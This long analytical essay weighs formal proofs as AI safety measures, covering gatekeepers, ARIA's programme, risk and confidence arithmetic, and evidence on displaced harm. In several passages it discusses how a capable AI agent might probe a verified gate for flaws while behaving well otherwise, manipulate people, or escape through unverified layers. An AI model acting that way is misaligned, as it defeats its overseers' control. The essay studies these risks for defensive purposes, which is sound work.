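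Critics could fairly say that Ammann has given up the cases that worry them most. She answers that many narrow applications can add up to wide coverage, and that securing infrastructure would reduce the damage a rogue person or AI could do. This is the spending cap argument on a larger scale. An AI might persuade someone at a power company to help with an attack, and the attack could still fail because the grid's control software had no exploitable flaw. A proof about the software wouldn't help if that person had the authority to shut down the grid.

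A commenter under Ammann's reply, who works on the approach, described the benefit more generally. If every module in a system and every connection between modules has a guarantee, any remaining error must come from a mismatch between the world and either the model or the specification. This is nearly true by definition, but it helps a reviewer decide which questions to ask. The commenter's more substantial claim is that the conceptual problems of sufficiently narrowing the gap between the specification and the world are easier than those in other approaches to AI safety. The commenter doesn't argue for this, and critics would dispute it. The same person agrees with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk and sees the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several, which would make "guaranteed" the wrong name for it.

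### Omohundro's stronger claim

Omohundro argues that proof is necessary for safety against powerful AI. In his comment on Ammann's reply, he says that a complex system without a proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, because it will contain flaws and powerful AI will find them all. He says that the critics have the implication backwards, and he doesn't think formal verification makes safety easy.

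His solution is a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI can run any computation, but it has to produce a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is simple and takes little computation, so a small trusted program can supervise a much more capable AI. For DNA synthesis machines, he assumes that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences. The machine would then have to refuse anything not on the list, even if a powerful AI were trying to subvert it. The proposal therefore doesn't require anyone to prove which sequences are harmless to humans, although Hatfield-Dodds thought it did. The safety of the listed sequences would remain a residual claim, but biologists could examine it one sequence at a time.

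Omohundro cites the long record of insecure software as evidence that unproved systems have flaws. It is good evidence that most of them do, but it doesn't show that an AI would find every flaw. If it would, partial proofs also have a serious problem. Moon and Varshney's framework runs on an operating system and hardware that nobody has fully verified, so by Omohundro's reasoning a sufficiently powerful AI would escape by exploiting flaws in those layers. He accepts that proofs must cover those layers too, and says that protection against physical attack requires a model of the device and a proof of security against a specified class of adversary. But someone still has to judge whether that class includes the adversary the device actually faces.

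A weaker version of his argument is easier to defend. As AI makes flaws easier to find, a component that has only passed tests becomes less trustworthy, because attackers can search it more thoroughly than the testers did. A correct proof doesn't become less trustworthy in this way. This gives developers a reason to prove what they can, even if they can't prove everything.

But a component that is secure against attack can still do harm. Even if the company proved that nobody could break into its gate, the agent might send a permitted request that triggers an unknown flaw in a supplier's website. To rule that out, the proof would have to model the supplier's software and every other system the agent could reach.

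### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA has changed what it wants proofs for in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2024, it set out to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

The first big change came in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this work. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect systems such as power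 grids and air traffic control.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the projects were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

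Ammann, who has since taken over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which announced the funding, leaves open whether AI can help produce such proofs for industrial software at a scale and speed that matter.

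The original plan depended on a social version of effect exclusivity. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it, so every dangerous system would have needed one. A verified firewall works against any AI that attacks it, whether or not the AI's developer cooperates. ARIA's new plan therefore needs less cooperation, but it also does less to control what AI systems do.

Commenters under Ammann's reply had already disagreed about whether this kind of work counts as AI safety. One thought that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another answered that a safety plan might rely on a powerful, well-behaved AI, and that a thief who copied the AI could wreck the plan.

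In the revised thesis, Ammann also writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A defender would call this progress, because people who used to have to trust the whole system, including millions of lines of code, can now spend their time on the small part that needs human judgement. But trust can become concentrated without reducing the risk, so a critic would take the same sentence as an admission that the hard part is still there. The proofs have secured the parts that mattered least if most of the danger was always in the specification and the assumptions.

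The sentence fits both readings because it describes where the trust ends up, not how much risk comes with it. Ammann clearly doesn't regard the part that must still be trusted as easy. The programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in specifications, along with research on how those affected should decide which risks are acceptable. How far this can succeed depends on the application. For the company's payments, the part that must be trusted is mainly a list of suppliers and a spending cap. For an assistant that gives advice to the public, it would include a definition of harmful advice, which nobody yet knows how to write.

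## How the risks of separate claims add up

A proof that concentrates trust in a specification and its assumptions may have removed a lot of risk or hardly any, depending on how much of the risk it could address and how much of that it removed.

### What a proof takes off the total

Let *R* be the total probability of serious harm before anyone proves anything. Suppose a proof reaches a share *f* of that risk and removes a fraction *r* of the part it reaches. It takes *Rfr* off the total, so the risk left is

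*R*(1 − *fr*).

The risk outside the proof's reach is *R*(1 − *f*), both before and after. Dividing it by the risk left gives the share of the remaining risk that the proof never touched:

(1 − *f*)/(1 − *fr*).

*R* cancels out, so the same share can go with a large total or a tiny one.

The figures below are invented. They give the company agent from earlier a 10 percent chance of ever causing serious harm, and divide that chance according to what starts the first such harm. Later harms aren't counted, so the causes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up exactly.

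| First cause | Before the proof | After a proof that removes 90% of policy violations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions violate the policy | 4% | 0.4% |
| The policy is wrong | 2% | 2% |
| The agent's words manipulate someone | 2% | 2% |
| An authorized user misuses the agent | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 10% | 6.4% |
| Share outside the proof's reach | 60% | 94% |

Here *f* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.9. The proof removed more than a third of the total risk, and the share from claims it doesn't cover rose only because the total fell.

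A proof's worth is *fr*, the fraction of the total risk it removes, and nobody can work that out just from the share of the remaining risk that unproved claims carry. Suppose the total risk is 10 percent. A perfect proof that covers 95 percent of that risk cuts the total to 0.5 percent, while one that covers 5 percent cuts it only to 9.5 percent. Unproved claims carry all the remaining risk in both cases.

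This doesn't refute the critics, because *f* limits how much any proof can reduce the total risk. In the example, even a perfect proof about policy violations can't bring the total below 6 percent. Once the proof removes 90 percent of violations, raising that to 99 percent lowers the total by only another 0.36 percentage points, while cutting each of the other three risks by a tenth would lower it by 0.6. The critics' premise about people and meaning amounts to claiming that *f* is small.

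A proof can also reduce harm that starts with causes it does not directly address. If a proven spending cap also prevented a quarter of the serious harm that starts with persuasion or misuse, those two rows would fall to 1.5 percent each and the total to 5.4 percent. In general, if channel *i* accounts for a share *f*<sub>*i*</sub> of the original risk *R*, and proof removes a fraction *r*<sub>*i*</sub> of that channel's risk, the remaining risk is *R*(1 − Σ*f*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub>).

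### When blocked harm comes back

The calculation so far assumes that harm blocked in one channel disappears. If a fraction *d* of it reappears somewhere else, the total becomes

*R*(1 − *fr*(1 − *d*)).

The proof about policy violations blocked 3.6 percentage points of risk. If half of that reappears through persuasion, misuse or gaps in the policy, the total risk is 8.2 percent. The proof is still worth having, but it removes only half as much risk as it seemed to. The share of the remaining risk that the proof doesn't cover rises only from 94 to 95 percent, so a reader couldn't tell from that share that the benefit had halved.

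If *d* is 1, the total goes back to 10 percent. *d* could exceed 1 if the substitute route did more damage than the blocked one. But displacement requires a person or an AI to look for another route. An agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake won't try persuasion when the gate blocks the payment. If half the blocked risk came from mistakes and half from deliberate attempts, and every deliberate attempt succeeded by another route, *d* would be one half. The actual value of *d* has to be estimated from evidence.

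### Confidence in a set of claims

Reviewers of a safety case seldom have a figure for *R*, but they do have some degree of confidence in each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates confidence with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose record shows that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty. The forecast is the claim, and confidence in it is 95 percent. Doubt, which is one minus confidence, is different from risk, because a claim can be false without anyone coming to harm.

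Suppose a top claim needs five subclaims, each with a confidence of 0.9. If they are independent, the confidence that all five hold is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59. If a proof raises one of them to 0.999, the overall confidence rises to 0.655. A perfect proof would only bring it to 0.656, the product of the other four confidences. Raising those four to 0.95 each and leaving the fifth unproved at 0.9 would give 0.73.

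How much a proof adds depends on how confident people could be in the claim without it. If informal argument could have given the fifth claim a confidence of only 0.5, the proof would double the overall confidence, from 0.33 to 0.655. Proof therefore helps most with claims that would otherwise have very weak support, and adds little when testing has already been convincing. Defenders of proof say that claims about what an opaque model will try to do would have very weak support without it.

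Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, we can use the earlier limits on the chance that some subclaim fails. They imply that the confidence that all the subclaims hold is between one minus the sum of the doubts and the lowest confidence in any single subclaim. For five claims at 0.9, that is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.5 if no two claims can fail together, and 0.9 if all the doubts come from one possible mistake that would make every claim false. Proving one claim to 0.999 raises the lower limit to about 0.6 and leaves the upper limit at 0.9.

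Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Seven components supported the claim, and all were necessary. To reach 95 percent confidence in the claim, each component needs a confidence of about 99.3 percent, whether one multiplies the confidences or adds the doubts. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the components. A perfect proof of one component would hardly help, since the other six would still need about 99.1 percent each.

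They also explain why such results can be too pessimistic. The same budget and staff may serve several parts of the system, so the claims aren't independent. Every extra claim that carries any doubt also lowers the result, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one that leaves out the difficult questions. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, but the lower limit given by that sum holds even if the claims aren't independent.

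### The chance that the argument is flawed

Any figure for risk or confidence comes from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report really gives the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument's being sound. Then

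P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*).

They suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If that estimate had been one in a trillion, the total probability of catastrophe would have been almost the same.

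One in a thousand is a moderate estimate for the rate of flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Their most telling example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. An influential analysis used an argument of about thirty steps to put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth by creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark, who later argued for provably safe AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a flaw in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected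 estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the conclusion held even though the original argument was flawed.

Some experts have claimed far smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Anyone who takes such a number as the actual chance of disaster must believe that the argument behind it is almost infinitely unlikely to contain a dangerous mistake.

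Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can generally lower a probability estimate as easily as raise it, but they point out that when the estimate is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. Correcting for this doubt hardly changes a moderate estimate, and might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. The correction therefore matters little for estimates of AI risk as a whole, since *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of AI disaster as very far from tiny. It matters much more for a single channel that someone claims to have closed by proof.

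If the gate stops every policy violation when the proof's assumptions hold and none when they don't, then *r* in the formula is the probability that the assumptions hold. If they have a 10 percent chance of being false, the remaining risk from policy violations is 10 percent of 4 percent, or 0.4 percent, as in the table. If engineers reduce that chance to 1 percent, the remaining risk is 0.04 percent. No theorem about the gate, however strong, can reduce the risk further unless someone makes the assumptions more certain.

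Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. They think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation, partly because studies of hospital drug charts find the wrong dose in 1 or 2 percent of cases. A proof checker makes that chance very small, but it doesn't test whether the model is adequate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an error that checking their calculations would not have caught.

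A second argument helps against such mistakes if it doesn't share them. Before the Large Hadron Collider started operating, Mangano and a colleague gave three reasons why it wouldn't produce a dangerous black hole. Any black hole should decay rapidly. If it didn't, it would probably also be unable to shed its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes just as dangerous. If it could shed its charge, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each reason matters only if the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still thought the safety report should not settle the question.

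### What a parallel leg adds

Engineers had already suggested using diverse arguments to support safety claims about software. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this to design diversity, in which engineers build differently designed versions of a component so that one mistake is less likely to disable them all.

Independent doubts about a claim multiply, as the failure rates of redundant components do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95 percent confidence in the claim, and automated analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5 percent and 10 percent leaves a doubt of 0.5 percent. If both would miss the same problems,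 confidence stays at 95 percent.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined cases between these extremes. They modelled a two-legged argument about a safety system that should fail less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is a formal verification of the system against its specification. The other is a run of tests without failures, judged by an oracle, which is whatever decides if the system responded correctly. A wrong specification weakens both legs, because the oracle is then likely to be wrong too. People tend to derive the specification and the oracle from the same understanding of what the system must do.

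In Littlewood and Wright's example of the benefit, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. That is a large improvement, but still three times the 0.014 that comes from multiplying the doubts. An improvement this large also depends on assuming that the oracle is less likely to be right if the specification is right (38 percent) than if the specification is wrong (71 percent), which is the opposite of what Littlewood and Wright expect in practice. If the dependence is equally strong in the direction they expect, with everything else unchanged, their formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.09.

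They also give an example with the expected kind of dependence, in which verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both together leave 0.062. Adding the proof to existing test results therefore reduces the doubt by about a sixth. If the dependence is stronger still, adding the proof lowers confidence.

Passing verification can lower confidence because a pass is also some evidence that the specification is wrong. Many systems would fail verification against a correct specification, but Littlewood and Wright assume, to be cautious, that any system will pass against a wrong one. For example, a framework that let every request through would have satisfied the trivially true rules in Moon and Varshney's specifications.

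Tests can have the same effect. In an extreme example, an expert is 99.6 percent confident that a system meets its target. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence drops to 67 percent. The expert had expected a good system but not a perfect one. Given these beliefs, a working oracle (the means of judging whether each test passed) would have reported about seven failures, so a run with none suggests that the oracle is missing them. The probability that the oracle is defective rises from less than 1 percent to about 47 percent. The example shows that a clean record can be a reason to check the oracle, but Littlewood and Wright found it by searching for parameter values that would produce such a result, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these.

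### A channel that may be perfect

Dependence causes similar trouble when two components protect the same system, because both may fail in the same hard situations. Suppose one request in a hundred is hard, and each component independently fails on a tenth of the hard requests and on no others. Each then fails on one request in a thousand. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, but the actual rate is one in ten thousand. In *architecture arguments and confidence*, Rushby writes the probability of joint failure as the product of the two rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same situations are difficult for both components. The covariance is hard to estimate in practice.

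Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for one kind of design. Channel A is an ordinary component that people expect to contain faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so both have to fail before anything goes wrong. Channel B can fail only if it isn't perfect, and whether it is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. So, for a randomly chosen demand,

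P(the system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

There is no longer a covariance term, so the two probabilities can simply be multiplied. If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in a hundred thousand demands. This is probably the best calculation for defenders of proof, because they can take full credit for a proof without having to be certain of it.

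Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation. Failure is judged against the critical claims of the safety case rather than the specification, which might be flawed. Software that has been proved correct against its specification can therefore still be imperfect, and the chance that B is imperfect includes the chance that its specification is wrong.

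The result is also about known probabilities. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, describe it as holding at the aleatory level, meaning the level of chance in the world rather than an assessor's uncertainty about the numbers. An assessor who is unsure of both numbers may have reason to think they are high or low together. Suppose the same team built both channels. If the team is good, A's failure rate is 0.0001 and the chance that B is imperfect is 0.001; if it is poor, they are 0.0019 and 0.019. If a good team and a poor one are equally likely, the averages are again 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is nearly twice the product of the averages.

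For the company agent, channel A could be the model's own training, which limits its requests for forbidden payments to one job in a thousand. Channel B is the gate, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that matters. Refusing a payment leaves the system in a safe state. The chance of a forbidden payment on any job is then at most one in a hundred thousand, as long as the agent's attempts are independent of whether the gate is flawed.

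A capable agent that wanted to get past the gate would break that condition. It could probe for a flaw, attempt the payment if it found one, and behave well otherwise. Only the 1 percent chance that the gate has a flaw would then limit the risk. The product therefore holds for mistakes and blind attempts, but the training can't be counted as added protection against an agent that searches for flaws first.

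### When each side's arithmetic holds

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts throughout a safety case. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because the resulting confidence is very low and hardly depends on the argument's content. They now choose a rule for each step according to how its subclaims relate. In their example, three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of about 0.61, while adding the doubts gives 0.55.

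| How the three subclaims relate | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | at least 0.55 |
| All must hold, doubts independent | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Each supports the whole claim, doubts overlap completely | 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole claim, doubts independent | 0.997 |

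The figure for claims that build on each other uses the confidence in each claim given that the earlier ones hold. In this example, that confidence is 0.89 for the second claim and 0.95 for the third.

Critics of proof rely on the rules for claims that must all hold. These rules are right if the question is whether the top claim is true and any false subclaim would defeat it. Defenders can use the figure of 0.997 only if a proof and something else support the same claim for different reasons. A proof about the gate and a study of the agent's emails don't qualify, since neither would make up for the failure of the other.

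Defenders who point to the fall in total risk are using the rule for separate parts of the risk. If the company's four subclaims each have a confidence of 0.9 and are weighted by their shares of the original risk (0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2), raising the first to 0.999 lifts the weighted confidence from 0.9 to 0.94 and cuts the doubt by about two-fifths. This is the earlier formula *R*(1 − *fr*), with doubt in place of risk. It holds if the parts don't overlap, the weights are right and little of the blocked harm comes back.

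Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA objected that averaging can make an argument with nineteen strong subclaims and one very weak one look strong. If nineteen proven subclaims each had a confidence of 0.99 and one about persuasion had 0.1, an equally weighted average would be about 0.95, while multiplying would give about 0.08. The average would be badly misleading if most of the risk came from persuasion.

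Bloomfield and Rushby answer that nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have accepted every subclaim as true, and reviewers would surely not accept one with so little support. This protects the method, but it also means that an AI safety case fails if reviewers can't accept the claim that the agent won't manipulate people, however much is proved about the gate. On the invented figures, that proof still cuts the chance of serious harm from 10 percent to 6.4 percent. An engineer deciding what to build next has good reason to want that reduction, but a regulator may still have to refuse to approve the agent.

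## Whether removing one kind of failure lowers the total or shifts it

A regulator deciding whether to approve the company's agent would want to know what fraction of the harm blocked by the gate will occur some other way. This fraction is *d* in the earlier formula, which doesn't give its value. People in software security, counterterrorism and policing have measured what happened after one route to harm was closed off, and their results vary widely.

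Chance failures don't adapt when one route is blocked, but a burglar who finds the door locked may try a window. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) draws this distinction for software. The safety-critical industry traditionally plans for random, independent failures, but security engineers have to plan for an intelligent adversary who can drive a system into the states where it fails.

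### Fewer memory errors in Android

Security flaws in software involve both chance and an adversary, because programmers introduce them by accident and attackers then look for them. In a memory-safety error, a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, for example past the end of the space set aside for a message. An attacker can often use such an error to run their own code. Programmers using the languages C and C++ must avoid these errors themselves, while Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent almost all of them automatically.

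Around 2019, Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages, leaving most of the old code in place. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). The number rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds. For 2024, Google (2024) projected 36, based on a count of 27 by September. For 2025, Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) gives only a share, with memory-safety errors making up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities.

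One kind of vulnerability can make up a smaller share even if the total hasn't fallen, because other kinds may have become more common. Dividing Google's counts of that kind by its shares gives a rough estimate of the totals.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Implied number of other vulnerabilities | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 | about 290 |
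| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 | about 240 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 | about 150 |

Android's vulnerability counts looked more like displacement in 2022 than in 2024. By 2022, memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen by 138 and others had risen by about 80. Google said at the time that its monthly security bulletins still listed around 20 vulnerabilities, much as before. By 2024 the total had fallen to about half its 2019 level. If the whole rise in other vulnerabilities since 2019 were displacement, *d* would be nearly 0.6 for 2022 but less than 0.25 for 2024. The rise may have had other causes, though. Android's code was growing, and bug hunters may have turned to other kinds of vulnerability as memory errors became scarcer.

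The vulnerabilities that remained were also less dangerous on average. In 2022, memory-safety errors made up 36 percent of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins, but 86 percent of the critical ones and 89 percent of the remotely exploitable ones. A flaw that bypasses one permission usually exposes one set of data, while a memory error can give an attacker everything the affected program can reach. So the damage would probably have fallen even if a flaw of another kind had replaced each memory error.

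Google concludes that the overall security risk has fallen. This is probably right, although Google is judging its own programme and counts flaws that people found, not attacks that succeeded. An attacker may need only one or two working flaws, so halving the number of flaws doesn't necessarily halve the number of attacks. The change of language was also only one cause of the fall. Google was improving its tools for finding and containing errors in the old code, and vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

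A memory-safe language guarantees much less than a full proof of correctness. Fisher and her co-authors rank formal methods by the strength of their guarantees, with type systems, the automatic checks these languages rely on, at the bottom and proofs of full functional correctness at the top. A Rust compiler can rule out most memory errors in a payment program without checking that the program pays the right person. Programmers can mark sections of Rust as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, and about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in these sections. In 2025, Google came close to releasing a memory error in one of them. Vander Stoep nonetheless estimates that Rust code in Android has over a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than C and C++, although he bases the Rust figure on that single near miss.

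Android is therefore good evidence that removing a whole class of error can lower the total, and a weak guarantee was enough to do it. But nobody was trying to put errors into Android's code. An AI trying to get past a gate is more like the people who try to exploit those errors.

### Red teams against a verified helicopter

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested proofs against people who were trying to get around them. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. The programme first hired a red team of professional attackers to break into the unmodified vehicles. After six weeks with the documentation and source code, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. It also took control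 of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

Researchers then rebuilt the software, starting with the quadcopter's. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new code had no memory errors and that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly, and failed. Its members knew the design well and had taken part in design meetings, according to Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program*.

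In the next phase the researchers added an unverified camera system running on Linux, because designers can rarely replace all of a vehicle's software. They isolated it with seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that programs in one partition can't interfere with those in another. This time the red team started inside the camera system with full administrator rights. It destroyed the camera software during a flight but couldn't get out of the partition or affect the flight controls. DARPA repeated the attack on the Little Bird with two test pilots on board, and the red team failed again.

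The red team had strong reason to look for another route and found none within the rules of the test, which is better evidence for the defenders than the Android figures. However, the rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access. They also limited the task to wireless attacks, so the tests couldn't show whether an enemy would have stolen an operator's credentials or persuaded the operator to give a harmful order. Critics expect an adversary to take these excluded routes once the software is secure.

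A later demonstration partly accounted for people. The researchers added a proven geofence, which keeps the helicopter inside a set area whatever the rest of its software does. They showed that malware couldn't make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker loaded it or it came already installed on a camera. The geofence works like the spending cap on the company's agent, and it wouldn't stop an authorized operator from doing harm inside the area.

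It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and the researchers gave it message authentication, a new operating system and better separation between components. Fisher and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a vehicle that had the same redesign without proofs. An ordinary redesign would have stopped some of the red team's first attacks, though perhaps not attackers who already had administrator rights in the next partition.

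### Secure parts, insecure uses

Cryptography has had strong mathematical foundations for decades, so it gives some idea of where failures occur when one part of a system is much stronger than the rest. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) classified 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities from a public database, dated January 2011 to May 2014. Only 46 (17 percent) were in the cryptographic libraries that experts write for others to use. The other 223 were in individual applications. In 79 of these, programmers had failed to encrypt something, such as a stored password. In another 42, the application did not properly check the certificate that proves a server's identity, and in 25, programmers had written a secret key into the program itself.

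If every library had been perfect, more than four-fifths of these vulnerabilities would have remained. If every vulnerability were equally dangerous, *f*, the share of the original risk that the proof covers, would be 0.17. They weren't equally dangerous, because a flaw in a library can affect everyone who relies on it, not just the users of one application. An error in GnuTLS, a library for secure connections, had broken hundreds of software packages for more than ten years. If the vulnerabilities were weighted by harm, the libraries' share could be much larger than 17 percent.

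Lazar and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities of one period, so critics can't use these figures to show that securing one part moves the failures elsewhere. Safer libraries aren't the reason programmers forget to encrypt passwords. To show displacement, someone would have to compare mistakes in applications before and after the libraries improved. The figures do support the critics' claim about how much a proof can leave out.

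Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) analysed 936 open-source Java applications and found that 88 percent still failed to use cryptographic interfaces securely, although attackers can't exploit every misuse. Better interfaces can prevent some misuse. Lazar and colleagues describe Keyczar, a library that provides simple functions for encrypting and decrypting and chooses the settings automatically. A programmer who uses it can't pick a weak cipher by mistake, but can still forget to encrypt.

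Most of the flaws inside cryptographic libraries do not concern the cryptography either. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021), a study of such libraries, cryptographic issues made up 27 percent of the vulnerabilities and memory errors 37 percent, according to PortSwigger's *‘Complexity is an even worse enemy of security in cryptographic software’*. A proof that an encryption algorithm was secure on paper would have missed those memory errors, but a memory-safe language could have prevented most of them.

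### People in data breaches

Data breaches seem to be better evidence for the critics, since most of them involve people. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual review by the American telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and found a "human element" in 62 percent of them, up from 60 percent the year before. But the human element includes much more than persuasion. In the previous edition, according to DomainTools, its largest component was the abuse of login credentials, at 32 percent of breaches, followed by social actions such as phishing at 23 percent and errors at 14 percent, with some overlap. Since 2024 Verizon has excluded malicious misuse by authorized users from the measure, according to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024).

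A breach with a human element may also have depended on a technical flaw. For example, an employee might open an attachment that exploits an error in a document reader. Removing that error through proof would have prevented the breach. Proofs might therefore have stopped some of the 62 percent of breaches that involved a human element.

Most recently, attackers have shifted towards software. They got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31 percent of breaches, more than by any other route, while credential abuse, the leading route a year earlier, fell to 13 percent. Verizon describes hackers as shifting their focus "from tricking people to exploiting systems". Phishing stayed level at 16 percent, so the decline was mainly in the use of stolen or guessed credentials. Organizations also became slower to repair known flaws. They fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical ones in 2025,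 compared with 38 percent in 2024, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

This fits the idea that attackers prefer whichever route is easiest at the time. If they do, people aren't always the weakest link, and closing the software route would block many attacks that now succeed, but some of those attackers would go back to phishing. We can't tell how many from Verizon's figures, because shares add up to the same total however many breaches there are, and the number of breaches Verizon examines depends on which organizations send it data.

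### Hijackers and burglars

Terrorism provides a well-known case of displacement. Airports introduced metal detectors in the early 1970s to stop hijackings. Using records of international terrorist attacks over time, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) that hijackings fell after the detectors came in, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. They argued that terrorists can seek publicity or concessions in several ways, so making hijacking harder encourages them to substitute another method.

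Many hijackings kill no one, while every successful assassination kills someone. So displacement could be worse in deaths than the number of attacks suggests, and *d* could even exceed 1. But the detectors also stopped hijackers who had no political aim and were unlikely to become assassins. Historical records can't completely separate the detectors' effect from everything else that changed in those years, though the pattern is what we would expect from determined groups with several methods available.

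Ordinary crime usually behaves differently. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras to make crimes harder to commit in particular places. They looked for crime that had moved to another place, time, target or method, or turned into another kind of offence, and found such displacement in only a minority of the comparisons. The opposite effect, in which crime also falls outside the area or kind of offence that a measure covers, was about as common. In the smaller group of studies that allowed an overall calculation, less crime generally moved to nearby areas than was prevented.

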